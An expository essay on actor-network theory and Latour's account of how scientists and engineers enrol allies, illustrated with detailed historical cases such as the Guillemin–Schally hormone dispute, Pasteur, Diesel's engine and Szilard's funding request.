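# Enrolling allies in science and engineering, and what it implies for AI

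## Where the idea of enrolling allies came from

The French scholars Bruno Latour and Michel Callon and the British sociologist John Law developed actor-network theory, an approach to studying science and technology, in the 1980s. It holds that a scientific fact or a machine succeeds when its makers recruit enough allies, which can include instruments, microbes and earlier results as well as colleagues, funders and customers. If technical success depends on winning people over, must an AI built to succeed technically be good at persuasion?

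The approach grew out of a disagreement about how much of science a sociologist is entitled to explain.

### From the norms of science to its content

In *The Normative Structure of Science*, Merton (1942), the American who founded the sociology of science, separated the methods of science and its stock of knowledge from the values and customs that govern scientists, and said he would discuss only the customs. He identified four norms. Universalism means judging a claim by impersonal criteria, whatever the race, nationality or class of the person who makes it. "Communism", which here has nothing to do with the political party, means that findings belong to the whole community, so secrecy is ruled out. Disinterestedness means putting the advance of knowledge before private gain, and organized skepticism means withholding judgement until the evidence is in.

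On this view, allies should have no say in what counts as true. They may help a scientist get a post or a prize, but a scientific community that accepted or rejected claims because of friendship or nationality would be breaking its own rules. Merton wrote when Nazi ideologues were claiming that "Aryan" science was superior, and he remarked that no Nuremberg decree could invalidate the Haber process, the industrial method of making ammonia.

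Merton and his associates therefore did not try to explain scientific knowledge itself. In *Here and Everywhere*, a survey of the field by one of its participants, Shapin (1995) recalls the consensus around 1970 that sociologists might explain scientific errors or the growth of scientific institutions, but not genuine scientific knowledge.

David Bloor, of the University of Edinburgh, thought this lopsided. In 1976 he set out four conditions for a sociology of knowledge, which he called the strong programme. According to the course notes *SOCI 325*, which reproduce his wording, it should look for the causes of belief, be impartial between truth and falsity, and apply the same treatment to its own findings. It should also be symmetrical: "The same types of cause would explain, say, true and false beliefs." In the 1860s, for example, the naturalist Félix Pouchet and Louis Pasteur disagreed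 over spontaneous generation. Pouchet held that microbes could arise in a sterile infusion, and Pasteur held that they always came from outside. A historian who traces Pouchet's view to ideology, and Pasteur's to the behaviour of microbes, breaks Bloor's symmetry rule. Both men had convictions, patrons and experiments, so the historian should give the same kind of explanation for each man's view.

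The rule is narrower than it can seem. Bloor accepted that non-social causes also help produce beliefs, and Shapin points out that using the same methods to explain why people found two beliefs credible does not imply that the beliefs are equally true. Critics still object that the truth of a belief is often the best explanation of its success.

From 1975 Latour spent almost two years observing scientists in Roger Guillemin's laboratory at the Salk Institute in California, where Guillemin's group was isolating the hormones by which the brain controls the pituitary gland. He and the British sociologist Steve Woolgar described what he saw in *Laboratory Life* (1979). They approached the laboratory much as an anthropologist approaches an unfamiliar village, and were struck by the amount of writing. Technicians used instruments to turn samples into curves, the scientists put the curves into papers,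 and other scientists took up statements from those papers or dropped them. Latour and Woolgar sorted the statements by how they were qualified, from conjectures, through claims still attached to a name, a date and a method, to things so familiar that nobody bothered to say them. A statement became a fact as it lost its qualifications, and the scientists then talked as though what it described had always been there to find.

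Latour's *Science in Action* (1987) later showed the same process at the level of single sentences. Andrew Schally, Guillemin's great rival, had published an amino-acid sequence for a hormone that makes the pituitary release growth hormone. One sentence might say that, now that Schally has discovered the structure, hospitals can begin trials on patients with dwarfism. Its reader thinks about the trials and takes the structure for granted. Another might say that Schally has been claiming this structure for years, and that by a troubling coincidence it matches part of haemoglobin, a frequent contaminant of badly purified brain extract. Its reader starts to wonder about the purification in Schally's New Orleans laboratory. The sequence is the same in both sentences, and only the claims around it differ. Latour made up part of this exchange, though the dispute behind it was real. He concludes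 that a statement's status depends on the statements that follow it, each of which may undo the effect of the one before.

### Extending symmetry to things

Sociologists who followed Bloor's principle still explained much of science by social causes. Callon (1986), in *Some elements of a sociology of translation*, objected that this only moved the bias. Sociologists had learned to suspend judgement about nature but still treated classes, professions and interests as settled facts. Yet sociologists disagree about classes and norms as endlessly as physicists disagree about their own subject, so an explanation based on them is no more certain than what it explains. Interests are also often part of what is in dispute. When the French electricity utility EDF announced that electric vehicles were bound to spread by the end of the twentieth century, there was nobody an observer could have asked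 what the carmaker Renault really wanted.

Callon's remedy was generalised symmetry, in which the observer describes people and things in the same vocabulary and keeps to it when moving from the technical side of a controversy to the social side. He applied this to the case of three marine biologists who hoped, in the 1970s, to rebuild the dwindling scallop stock of St Brieuc Bay in Brittany with a technique they had seen in Japan. Their plan would work only if the fishermen went along with it, other biologists believed in it, and scallop larvae attached themselves to collectors that the researchers hung in the sea. Callon describes them all as partners in a negotiation. He compares counting larvae on a collector to counting ballots, since in both cases a few individuals stand for a large and silent population.

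Callon describes scallops in the same vocabulary as people, but he presents that vocabulary as the observer's choice, no more or less valid than others, rather than claiming that scallops have opinions. He also sets aside the question of what makes a larva attach. He insists, though, that the larvae could wreck the project just as surely as the fishermen could, so a list of its human backers would leave out some of what it depended on. Law, who edited the volume in which the scallop paper appeared, treated the Portuguese voyages to India the same way. They depended at once on hulls, crews, winds and tables of the sun's position, and Law called the work of fitting such different elements together "heterogeneous engineering".

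Actor-network theory differs from earlier sociology of science in treating the support of people and the behaviour of things as two parts of one job. For Callon, Latour and Law, anyone trying to establish a fact or build a machine has to secure both. Merton had wanted to keep social support out of the judgement of claims, while the Edinburgh school had counted it among the causes of belief.

### The basic terms

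In this vocabulary, an ally is anyone or anything whose support makes a claim or a machine harder to reject. One of the simplest allies in Latour's book is a set of metal plates. James Watson and Francis Crick, who worked out the structure of DNA in Cambridge, felt they couldn't firmly establish their model until the plates for the bases were ready, because anything else was too sloppy to convince a rival.

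An actant is any person or thing that someone represents and that can act for or against a claim. Latour wanted one word for both so that he wouldn't separate people from things in advance. Pasteur's microbes are a good example. They stayed out of his open, swan-necked flasks in the High Alps but appeared in Pouchet's flasks in the Pyrenees, and for a while each man could cite them as evidence.

The person who represents allies is a spokesman. A shop steward speaks for workers because they cannot all talk at once. The physicist Raymond Davis, who had built a huge tank in a South Dakota gold mine to detect neutrinos from the sun, spoke for the neutrinos, which cannot talk. A sceptic can ask of either man whether those he represents support what he says or whether he speaks only for himself.

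Enrolment means getting others to accept the role a project gives them and to keep to it. It usually takes some translation, which means restating what others want so that getting it depends on one's own project. The biologists of St Brieuc argued that anyone who wanted to keep earning a living from scallops first had to know how the larvae attach, which was the question they proposed to study. The fishermen therefore did not need to care about larvae for their own sake.

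When the allies hold together for long enough, the fact or device they support becomes what Latour calls a black box, something so settled that people use it without asking how it works. He borrowed the term from cybernetics, where engineers draw a box in place of any mechanism too complicated to show and note only its inputs and outputs.

### Science in the making and ready-made science

Latour begins *Science in Action* with two black boxes in one office. In October 1985 John Whittaker, a computer scientist visiting the Pasteur Institute in Paris, switches on his Eclipse MV/8000, and a picture of the DNA double helix comes up on the screen. His worries include his fellowship and whether his programs can usefully compare millions of base pairs, but not the helix or the computer. Latour then goes back to the years when both were in doubt. In 1951 nobody could say whether DNA had two strands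 or three, or whether it was a helix. In 1980 the Eclipse was a prototype called Eagle in the basement of Data General in Westborough, Massachusetts, and it could not run for more than a few seconds.

Watson had taken the chemical forms of the bases from textbooks, which agreed with one another, and with those forms he could pair each base with its own kind. Jerry Donohue, an American crystallographer who shared the office, told him that the textbooks were wrong. The maxim "get the facts straight" would have kept Watson with the textbooks. Instead he trusted Donohue, who knew more about hydrogen bonds than almost anyone alive and in six months had never talked about things he did not understand. Watson gave up his model. With the forms that Donohue recommended, adenine paired with thymine had the same shape as guanine paired with cytosine. This explained the matching quantities of those bases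 that chemists had found in DNA and suggested how a gene might copy itself. Other scientists could still have refuted the new model, but Lawrence Bragg, the head of the laboratory, accepted it. So did Maurice Wilkins and Rosalind Franklin, who had the X-ray pictures, and eventually the chemist Linus Pauling, who had published a rival structure.

Eagle's development went less smoothly. Debugging was a year behind schedule, the supplier of a crucial new chip was going bankrupt, and a competitor's machine was selling well. Tom West, who led the project, lobbied the rest of the company while his engineers hunted for faults. At one stage the machine crashed about every four hours. West and one of his deputies even disagreed about what was efficient. The deputy wanted to write a program that would simulate the finished computer, so that the team could test its code without waiting for hardware,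 but West thought this would take too long. Whether the simulator was efficient depended on whether a programmer could finish in six weeks a job that should have taken a year and a half, and no one could know that beforehand.

Latour draws this contrast as the two faces of the Roman god Janus. One face stands for ready-made science, in which people accept a machine because it works and a structure because it is right. The other stands for science in the making, in which acceptance comes first. Eagle could not win people over by working well because it did not yet work well, and each department that tried it found new faults for the engineers to fix. Latour's first rule of method is to study facts and machines while they are still being made, and not to explain how a dispute ended by an answer that people had only once it was over.

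Both stories come from books about successes, Watson's memoir and Tracy Kidder's account of the Eagle team, and Latour did not observe the work in either one himself. The stories are good evidence of what it is like to work before the outcome is known, but weaker evidence that support decides the outcome. Pauling's three-stranded model of DNA failed even though he was one of the most admired chemists in the world.

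### The first principle

Latour draws his first principle from such cases: "The fate of facts and machines is in later users' hands." He adds that their qualities are a consequence, not a cause, of what people do collectively. A statement is like a rugby ball, which sits on the grass unless a player picks it up. But unlike the ball, a claim or prototype changes as it passes between people, who add to it, adapt it, or put it to uses its author never had in mind.

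On a modest reading, the principle means that a result nobody uses has no effect on science or industry, whatever its merits, and few people would deny that. On a bolder reading, uptake is what makes a statement true or a machine efficient. Latour leans toward this reading when he writes that a sentence by itself is "neither a fact nor a fiction". Even the modest reading implies that scientists and engineers must recruit allies wherever success means that other people use their results.

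It also creates a dilemma for the fact-builder. If others ignore the claim, it remains a private opinion, and if they embrace it, they may change it beyond recognition. Latour argues that the builder must enrol other people and keep their behaviour predictable at the same time. The second task affects the design itself, because the surest way to keep people's support is to build something that suits them. Data General's marketing department said customers wanted a 32-bit computer that would still run their old software, and West decided to build one. His engineers thought the design an ugly patchwork, and some of the best of them, who wanted to start afresh, left. By choosing compatibility, a specification that governed the whole machine, West was also deciding whose support he most needed to keep.

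## How a scientific claim becomes too costly to dispute

Anyone building a fact also has to deal with people who refuse to support it. In the first two chapters of *Science in Action*, Latour follows an imaginary dissenter who begins by doubting a sentence and eventually needs his own laboratory to continue. At each stage, fewer people would have the means to go on.

Latour contrasts this story with Galileo's remark that in the physical sciences a thousand orators like Demosthenes and a thousand philosophers like Aristotle would lose to any average man who happened to hit on the truth. Latour expects the average man to lose, because by the time a dispute has become technical he faces far more than two thousand opponents, many of them nonhuman.

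### Doubting the text

One man tells another about a new cure for dwarfism, which he read about in a newspaper article by someone with a doctorate. His friend suggests that the writer was probably an unemployed physicist. The first man replies that the article cited a paper in *Nature* by Schally, a Nobel laureate, and six colleagues, funded by the big American agencies. The friend gives way, though neither man has read the paper, because disputing the claim would now mean calling Schally and his colleagues careless or dishonest, along with the journal's referees, the agencies' committees and the people who award the Nobel Prize. But the claim was wrong, because the hormone behind the supposed cure turned out to be a piece of haemoglobin.

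A more stubborn reader who opens the paper also has to deal with its references. One of Schally's papers on the hormone cites thirty-five others, published between 1948 and 1971. Some of them supply the methods, so a reader who doubts the sequence of amino acids has to dispute the methods chemists developed for reading such sequences. Schally used other references to defend against objections. Researchers had tried and failed to replicate his result with a radioimmunoassay, a technique that uses antibodies and radioactive labels to measure tiny amounts of a substance, so he cited a paper that questioned whether the technique was adequate for rat growth hormone.

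A hostile reader can also use a paper's references to find where to attack it, and authors have little control over how later writers use their work. Daniel Veber and five colleagues had pointed out that Schally's sequence resembled the start of one of the chains of pig haemoglobin. Schally mentioned the resemblance in a note added in proof and said that its significance remained to be established. According to Latour, every later writer who cited Veber's paper took the resemblance as a fact and used it against Schally.

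The last defence inside a paper is its data. In 1982 Guillemin's group published a different structure for the hormone, extracted from tumours in the pancreas of a patient with acromegaly, a disease of excessive growth. Latour rewrites a dense passage of this paper as a dialogue in which each technical detail answers an objection. One objection is that the tissue might have decayed, but the team had diced it and put it in liquid nitrogen within two to five minutes. Another is that there might have been too little hormone to work with, but one tumour had 5,000 times the activity that the group had found in the rat hypothalamus, the part of the brain that normally makes the hormone. The paper then shows a graph of the purified substance, marked with the hormone activity of each portion, and the caption gives the size of the column and the rate of flow. Anyone who still disbelieves the paper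 has to find something wrong with the graph.

Latour guesses, without survey data, that about 90 per cent of readers give up and perhaps 9 per cent accept the claim and use it. The few who remain have to go and see where the graph came from.

### Doubting the laboratory

In the second chapter the dissenter visits a man Latour calls the Professor, who has published a graph showing that endorphin, a substance from the brain, acts like morphine. The Professor hangs a strip of guinea pig gut in a glass chamber of nutrient fluid. The gut contracts regularly, and each contraction sends an electric pulse that moves a pen across paper. When he injects endorphin the peaks shrink, and when he adds naloxone, which counteracts morphine, they recover. Latour calls any set-up that produces a picture for a scientific paper an instrument, so this one qualifies, and a statistical office with hundreds of pollsters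 can too.

Disputing the paper took a good library, but disputing the graph takes guinea pigs, surgical lamps, technicians, morphine and some scarce purified endorphin, along with the skill to handle them all. The dissenter injects both substances himself and gets the Professor's result. He asks how he can know what is in the vial, and the Professor shows him the logbook, the columns that separate brain extract into fractions, and a high-pressure chromatograph, in which a pure substance leaves a single peak. If even one amino acid in a hundred were different, there would be a second peak. Only two of the pure fractions have any effect on the gut, and the Professor has run the test thirty-two times, so the dissenter thanks him and leaves.

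To keep disputing the claim, the dissenter would have had to find a fault in the chromatograph, the columns, the optics that read its fractions, the physiology of the gut, or the honesty of the whole laboratory. He could try, but each instrument is a black box with a long history of successful use, and opening one leads to others, such as the microprocessors that handle the chromatograph's data. Latour compares the rising effort this takes to an exponential curve.

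Latour made the scene up, so it explains his argument but doesn't show how often such visits end this way. He also describes a real visit that went the other way. At the turn of the twentieth century René Blondlot, a physicist in Nancy, announced a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays, and for a few years it had its own theories and medical uses. Robert Wood, an American physicist who doubted the papers, went to see the experiment. In the dimly lit room he secretly removed the aluminium prism that was meant to produce the rays, and Blondlot went on reporting the same results from his screen. Wood needed no laboratory and hardly any money. Blondlot had published in reputable journals, but this did not make his claim harder to dispute, because the link between his rays and what he saw on the screen failed as soon as Wood tested it.

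Wood carried out what Latour calls a trial of strength, in which an opponent tests the links between a spokesman and the things he speaks for. If the links hold, other people treat the spokesman as reporting what is there and call him objective. If they break, he turns out to have spoken only for himself, and people call him subjective. In Latour's usage, either label can change with the next trial.

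### Building a better laboratory

A dissenter who has neither given in nor found a weak link needs his own results from a better laboratory than his opponent's. Latour describes four ways to get such a laboratory.

The dissenter can borrow more black boxes and bring them in earlier, which leaves less to argue about. Bacteriologists once grew microbes in liquids such as urine, where only a trained eye could see them, so people could dispute whether the flask contained any at all. After the German bacteriologist Robert Koch began to grow them on a solid medium, anyone could see them as coloured patches on a white background.

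He can also make the opponent's allies change sides. Latour imagines a shop steward who says that all the workers want a rise of 3 per cent and are ready to strike for it. Public meetings loudly confirm this. The manager then puts the same workers to a different test, a secret ballot, in which 9 per cent vote to go on striking and 80 per cent would settle for 2 per cent.

Pasteur and Pouchet did much the same with microbes. Pasteur's flasks stayed clear in the High Alps but went bad at low altitude, which pointed to germs in the air. When Pouchet's sterile hay infusion filled with microbes in the supposedly clean air of the Pyrenees, the microbes seemed to support spontaneous generation instead. Pasteur then examined Pouchet's procedure and showed that his mercury was contaminated. The microbes again counted as evidence for Pasteur's claim, and people came to explain Pouchet's view by his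 ideology and religion. But the mercury may not fully explain Pouchet's result. In the 1870s, after Pasteur had won the argument, microbiologists found that hay can carry spores that survive boiling, so Pouchet's infusion might have filled with microbes however carefully he worked.

The dissenter can also bring in an ally that nobody has yet described. Finally, once that ally's properties are settled, he can use it as a routine tool, so that his next result rests on one more black box. Guillemin's laboratory used all four methods, though it found its new ally partly by accident.

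### Schally and Guillemin

According to the biographical review *Roger Guillemin*, Guillemin and Schally joined forces in 1957 and spent five frustrating years looking for the hormones of the hypothalamus. This research was so expensive that few people who doubted either man could have repeated his work. Guillemin's group worked through millions of sheep brains before it established the structure of its first hormone in 1969. In his Nobel lecture, *Aspects of Hypothalamic Regulation of the Pituitary Gland*, Schally (1977) reported getting 11 milligrams of another of these hormones from 250,000 pig hypothalami.

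Schally relied on the rat tibia assay to detect the hormone that releases growth hormone. The assay takes cartilage growth in a rat's shinbone as a sign of growth hormone. Guillemin tried it and found the results erratic. The cartilage might have grown because of growth hormone or some other chemical, and sometimes it might not have grown at all. In several harsh papers, he urged extreme caution about Schally's claims.

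He also changed the instrument. His laboratory kept rat pituitary cells alive in culture, added the extract, and measured how much growth hormone the cells released, using radioimmunoassay, the technique that Schally had tried to discount. The new test needed several technicians and took up to a week, but it gave clearer answers and was harder to dispute. A physiologist with a little training could quibble about the length of a strip of cartilage, but would have had to challenge molecular biology, immunology and the physics of radioactivity to dispute the new figures.

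The haemoglobin match did Schally more harm, and it must have taken far less work. Veber's group only had to compare Schally's ten amino acids with a haemoglobin sequence that chemists already regarded as settled. The obvious conclusion was that Schally had purified a contaminant. In his second chapter, Latour credits Guillemin with showing this, although his first chapter makes clear that the match was Veber's. Schally had left himself a way out by writing that only further studies could prove that his molecule was the hormone.

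This left the field with a discredited hormone and no replacement. Guillemin's collaborator Paul Brazeau then applied purified extract, which should have contained the real releasing hormone, to the cultured cells, but they released less growth hormone than before. Guillemin reprimanded him, and the two checked the assay, the purification and the radioimmunoassay much as a hostile visitor would have. On the third attempt the cells still released less. To keep believing that the extract should increase release, they would have had to conclude that Brazeau was incompetent or re-examine every instrument in the laboratory, so they gave up that belief. The extract contained a different hormone, which blocks the release of growth hormone and which Guillemin named somatostatin.

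Latour says that a new object like this is at first only a list of what it does under test, and that it changes as the list grows. When another laboratory found somatostatin in the pancreas and showed that it also reduced insulin, its definition had to change. Meanwhile, Guillemin's laboratory was already using somatostatin as a settled substance in a new assay to search for the releasing hormone. Somatostatin, itself an ally, had become a black box that rivals also had to match.

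Schally's lecture gives a less dramatic account of the discovery. He credits Brazeau and his colleagues with isolating somatostatin from sheep in 1973 and establishing its structure, but says that Krulich and colleagues had first observed it in the hypothalamus. So the result that surprised Guillemin's laboratory had a precedent. The laboratory added a pure substance with a known sequence of fourteen amino acids. Schally's group also isolated the hormone from pigs and found the same structure. This was better support than a friendly laboratory could have given, since few people had more reason to look for a fault. By then his group had also set up a radioimmunoassay for somatostatin, so he had accepted the general technique, despite his earlier doubts about its use for rat growth hormone.

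Latour goes too far when he writes that Schally had sought the wrong substance all along. Schally misidentified the releasing hormone, but it does exist, and Guillemin's group correctly described it in 1982. Their hormone came from tumours, and researchers later showed that the human hypothalamus makes an identical one, according to *The state of Sergipe contribution to GH research*, a history of the field. In a later review, Schally and Comaru-Schally credit the breakthrough to the endocrinologist Lawrence Frohman, who showed that tumours could produce the hormone.

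### What a trial of strength is

In *The Pasteurization of France*, Latour (1988) based a general philosophy on the trial of strength. The first part of the book is a history of Pasteur's movement, and the second, "Irreductions", sets out the philosophy in numbered propositions. Latour wrote "Irreductions" because critics kept insisting that something in science can't be explained socially. He traced their objection to the assumption that reason differs in kind from force, and explored what knowledge would look like without that assumption.

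Latour starts from the principle that nothing is, by itself, either reducible or irreducible to anything else. Nobody can therefore say in advance what a thing is capable of, and the only way to find out is to try it. He defines reality accordingly: "Whatever resists trials is real." Reality comes in degrees, because some things resist for longer than others. He uses "resist" to stand for many verbs, including "curdle" and "fold", so a trial need not be a fight. His examples include a surgeon sewing up a wound and a cook watching a white sauce change as the milk goes in. He also uses "force" broadly, to mean a person, a text or an object.

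In "Irreductions" Latour argues that an actant gains strength only by associating with others, and that to gain an advantage it need only lean on something slightly more durable than itself. This fairly describes what Guillemin did when he rested his case on the radioimmunoassay. Latour also uses the idea against relativists who say that anything goes, because he thinks they overlook the work that makes some claims stronger than others.

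The definition suits the discovery of new substances. Pierre and Marie Curie found that pitchblende, a uranium ore, contained something that made air conduct electricity. Hydrogen sulphide precipitated it, which ruled out uranium and thorium, and it would not dissolve in ammonium sulphide, which ruled out arsenic and antimony. Unlike lead, it stayed in solution when sulphuric acid was added, and unlike copper, it was precipitated by ammonia. Only bismuth remained, but when the Curies heated the material in a vacuum to 700°C, the bismuth stayed in the hottest part of the tube and the active substance gathered in the cooler part. They proposed the name polonium. For Latour, polonium at that moment was this list of results, and chemists turned it into a thing with a fixed nature only afterwards.

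Latour's definition of reality as whatever resists trials is harder to accept when the decisive test comes late. Schally's molecule had withstood some tests before anyone compared it with haemoglobin, and most people would say that it had been a piece of haemoglobin throughout. Latour allows for late tests by calling a thing real only for as long as the trials stay the same, though his critics dispute whether resistance amounts to truth. He holds himself to the same standard, writing in *The Pasteurization of France* that his own proofs are no more irrefutable than those of Pasteur's followers, and that he too must look for allies.

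Most of the allies in these disputes are instruments and substances, although Latour calls the process rhetoric, which suggests persuading people. The Professor relied on gut, columns and a chromatograph, Pasteur on flasks and mountain air, and Guillemin on cells and antibodies. Latour's list of the neglected allies of Pasteur's movement includes drains, agar gels, chickens and insects alongside the hygienists. People matter too. The friend in the first conversation gives in when faced with a list of names, and the visitor to the laboratory leaves partly because he can hear how exasperated everyone has become. Someone also had to pay for the laboratories and supply the brains. But Guillemin's authority over Brazeau did not change the result, and the cells kept releasing less growth hormone.

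## How researchers win funders, colleagues and users

Guillemin and Schally had rivals who read their papers closely, but Latour thinks most claims are never disputed because nobody cares enough about them. The third chapter of *Science in Action* is about the people a researcher needs before any dispute can begin, such as a firm that will lend a workshop or a navy that will pay for a prototype. Latour describes five ways to win them over, ranging from following other people to getting them to follow the researcher.

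He calls all five "translations", by which he means both moving people's attention from one place to another and restating what they want. Someone who tells a farmer that healthy sheep depend on microbiology does both, restating the farmer's wish for healthy sheep as a need for microbiology and moving the farmer's attention from the field to the laboratory. Callon, writing about the scallops, divided the same work into four stages.

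### Serving what others already want

The easiest way to find support is to offer people something that helps them reach a goal they already have. Latour imagines the German engineer Rudolf Diesel struggling with his new engine when someone offers him an instrument that plots the pressure in the cylinder as the piston moves. The area inside the curve measures the work done, so Diesel can show that his engine does more than its rivals. He accepts the instrument at once, and whenever he uses it to defend the engine, he also helps make the instrument standard equipment.

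Margaret Mead's report on Samoa spread in much the same way. Her mentor, the American anthropologist Franz Boas, was fighting eugenicists who had persuaded Congress to keep out immigrants with supposedly defective genes. Mead reported that culture rather than biology shaped girls' adolescence on one Samoan island. Boas and his allies cited her whenever the eugenicists attacked them, and each citation made her report look more like a settled fact. When the anthropologist Derek Freeman attacked the report decades later, he found his own backers among sociobiologists, who explain behaviour by evolution and had repeatedly faced Mead's counter-example.

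The recruiter needs very little power to do this, but they lose control over what their supporters make of the claim. After Pasteur produced a vaccine that worked on a few hens, health officers, vets and farming interests announced the beginning of the end of all infectious disease. Most physicians, whom he had not yet interested, thought the experiments were premature. Koch fared worse in Berlin in 1890. In Latour's telling, he alluded in a lecture to a possible vaccine against tuberculosis, and his audience stood and applauded as though he already had one. He did not dare to correct them. Patients flocked to the city for injections, and he could not give them what they had come for.

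### Asking others to change course

Latour says people rarely drop their own goals and adopt a recruiter's, though that would suit the recruiter better, because they do so only when they cannot pursue their goals in their usual way. He invents a rich businessman who wants scientists to find the neurons responsible for induction and deduction. The scientists say it is too early for that but ask him to fund their research anyway, and he sets up a foundation where they study rats in mazes and whatever else interests them. He never asked for this research, so he has no reason to keep paying unless he comes to care about the rats for their own sake.

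### Offering a short detour

The scientists would do better to tell the businessman that he can reach his goal, but only after a few years' work on how nerve cells signal to each other. Latour compares this offer to the serpent's advice to Eve. Such an offer appeals to people when they cannot take their usual road and the detour is clearly marked and looks short.

In the early twentieth century, naval architects put so much steel into battleships that magnetic compasses no longer worked on board, and the ships got lost. The American inventor Elmer Sperry proposed a gyrocompass, which does not depend on magnetism, but he did not yet have one that worked. Both sides understood that if the Navy paid for the development, it could get ships that steered a straight course, and Sperry could get a product to sell.

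However, they could not know how long it would take. Detours vary in length, so backers may come to feel that the researcher has hijacked their money. Ernest Lawrence persuaded medical foundations to pay for his huge accelerators at Berkeley as radiation sources for treating cancer, though he was also using them to advance particle physics. The foundations did not complain, but Diesel's backers were less patient.

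Diesel started from the French physicist Sadi Carnot's theory of the greatest efficiency that any heat engine could reach, and designed an engine to approach that limit by burning fuel without letting the temperature rise. He published a book and took out a patent, and Lord Kelvin was one of the few reviewers he convinced. He then needed someone to build the engine, and the Augsburg machine works, which later became MAN, took an interest because steam engines were so wasteful. Jääskeläinen's *Early History of the Diesel Engine* puts their efficiency at about 10 per cent. According to the trade magazine Commercial Motor, the firm's general director, Heinrich von Buz, paid for the work. MAN lent Diesel engineers, machine tools and a workshop, and expected to be making and selling engines again within a few years, on a larger scale.

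The first test, in August 1893, failed. Diesel had expected any fuel to ignite at high enough pressure, but only kerosene did, and only erratically. To mix the fuel and air properly, he had to inject them with compressed air. This required powerful pumps and extra plumbing, which made the engine large and expensive, so he lost the market for small engines. He also gave up burning the fuel at constant temperature, and struggled to reconcile the engine with his theory in a new edition of his book. But in February 1897 the engine reached an efficiency of 26.2 per cent. Diesel presented it to the public that June and began selling licences, which came with blueprints, a few engineers to help, and a promise to refund dissatisfied buyers.

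The licensees' engines stalled and broke apart. One after another, the licensees returned them and asked for their money back, and Diesel went bankrupt and had a nervous breakdown. The engine needed eleven more years of improvement after 1897, according to the University of Houston's *Rudolf Diesel*, a radio essay that draws on the historian Lynwood Bryant.

Latour says that MAN's managers became worried after a few years, and that a firm in this position may come to see the inventor as a parasite. But he also says that a few MAN engineers kept working on a new prototype after Diesel had lost control of it. It ran in a match factory by day, and they overhauled it every night. Around 1908 MAN had an engine that customers could simply buy. MAN had known from the start that it was paying for development. The backers who withdrew were the licensees, who thought they were buying a finished engine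 and found they had paid to join several more years of research.

### Reshaping interests and goals

So far the recruiter has had to work with people who know what they want, whether they can still get it in their usual way, and how far they will go to help someone else. Latour thinks they know too much, so he proposes getting round their explicit interests altogether. Ideally, he says, the people enlisted could not judge the length of the detour and nobody could tell who was enlisting whom, yet the researchers would still appear to be the only driving force. He lists five tactics. Some would work even on a person who understood exactly what the recruiter was doing, because they give that person new information, while others work only as long as the person does not notice a change.

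**Displacing goals.** The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard wanted the American military to fund work on an atomic bomb. In Latour's version, the generals replied that a new weapon takes a generation to develop, and suspected him of wanting the Army to pay for physics. Szilard accepted their aim of winning the war, but asked how they would win it with their old weapons if the Germans got the bomb first. This tactic works by informing people. The generals could know that Szilard wanted money for physics and still have good reason to fear a German bomb.

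Szilard's reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, give a messier account. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's technical information office, Szilard helped to draft the letter from Einstein that warned President Roosevelt about Germany. Roosevelt appointed a committee, which met on 21 October 1939. Szilard had planned to ask it only for an official blessing that he could take to private foundations, not for money. But another physicist brought up costs, and the Army's representative, Colonel Adamson, asked how much Szilard needed. Szilard said about $2,000 for graphite, and perhaps $6,000 with the experiments that might follow. The colonel replied that it usually took two wars to find out whether a new weapon was any good, and that morale won wars anyway, not weapons. Eugene Wigner, the most polite of the physicists, said this was very interesting, because he had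 always thought weapons were what made the Army so expensive, and if he was wrong, perhaps someone should cut its budget. The colonel told them they could have the $2,000.

The committee's $6,000 became available only in the spring of 1940. By then Szilard had written a paper on how to set up a chain reaction, and Einstein had let Roosevelt know that it would appear in print unless someone held it up. The fear of a German bomb may have persuaded the president, but in Szilard's account a joke about the colonel's budget persuaded the colonel. The threat to publish was a form of pressure, which Latour's list does not include.

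**Inventing new goals, and new groups to hold them.** Latour counts these as two tactics, but George Eastman used them together. He had expected everyone who used glass photographic plates to switch to his film, but few did. He concluded that to build a large business the company must "reach the general public and create a new class of patron" (quoted in American Heritage's *You Press the Button. We Do the Rest*, 2025). Latour describes this new class as everyone aged 6 to 96. Established groups accept only limited changes to their goals (MAN might agree to build a different engine, but not to make yoghurt), so a new goal alone would have been less useful.

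Eastman's first photographic outfit, bought in 1877, included a darkroom tent and the makings of a small chemistry laboratory. The Kodak of 1888 came loaded with film for 100 pictures. As the Metropolitan Museum of Art's *Kodak and the Rise of Amateur Photography* explains, the owner sent the whole camera back to Rochester, where the factory developed the film and reloaded the camera. Eastman created a want that few people had felt before, but he did it openly. With the slogan "You press the button; we do the rest", he let buyers know that they would depend on the company.

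A recruiter can also make new groups by sorting the same people differently. In the mid-nineteenth century, health officers who wanted to clean up cities met hostility between rich and poor, since each side suspected that new rules served the other. Pasteur and the hygienists, who campaigned for public health, instead sorted people into the sick, the immune and the healthy carriers of disease. This made it clear that a rich man's son could die because a poor maid carried typhoid, so rich families had their own reason to support the hygienists. That information was true, but the middle class of early nineteenth-century Edinburgh tried something similar with phrenology, which falsely claimed to read character from the shape of the skull. They hoped that people would judge a man by his skull rather than his ancestry. To resist them, opponents had to recruit anatomists, and a quarrel about class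 became one about how the cerebellum joins the rest of the body.

**Making the detour invisible.** The managers of a large company wanted more efficient cars. Their researchers convinced them that the answer was an electric car powered by fuel cells, which turn fuel directly into electricity. The research director then told them that the crucial problem was how the cells' electrodes behaved, and the engineers said an electrode was so complex that they should study a single pore. By the end, the board was paying for research on one pore and still saw this as the direct route to a better car.

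This tactic depends on people not noticing how far they have come. If the directors had seen the whole route at once, they might still have approved it, but they would have had to decide whether it was too long. Instead, they heard about each step separately, from people who needed the board's money. Latour's other example works differently, although he files it under the same tactic. After Prussia defeated France in 1871, an editorial told readers who wanted revenge that revenge needed healthy soldiers, health needed science, and science needed money, which parliament was about to cut, so they should write to their deputies. This route was also long, but the editorial printed every step, so a sceptical reader could stop at any of them and ask, for instance, whether poor health had really lost the war.

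**Winning the credit.** A researcher must make as many compromises as possible with as many people as possible to recruit allies, then shorten the list of people named to get the credit. Latour treats recruiting allies and getting credit as separate processes because a person can do well at one and badly at the other. In *The Pasteurization of France* he takes an example from Tolstoy. In 1812 the tsar gave the Russian general Kutuzov a diamond star for his victory at Tarutino, a battle he had spent weeks trying to put off and in which no column reached its objective on time.

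Joseph Lister, an English surgeon, read Pasteur on fermentation and reasoned that germs might infect wounds in a similar way. It took him years to turn this idea into a working method of antiseptic surgery. Other surgeons had thought of it before him, and Pasteur never made it work in an operating theatre. Lister openly credited Pasteur. According to Latour, Pasteur followed his allies' wishes to keep them, while working to make them look as if they were only applying his ideas. This way of winning credit works only if people overlook what everyone else did, whereas giving credit openly informs them.

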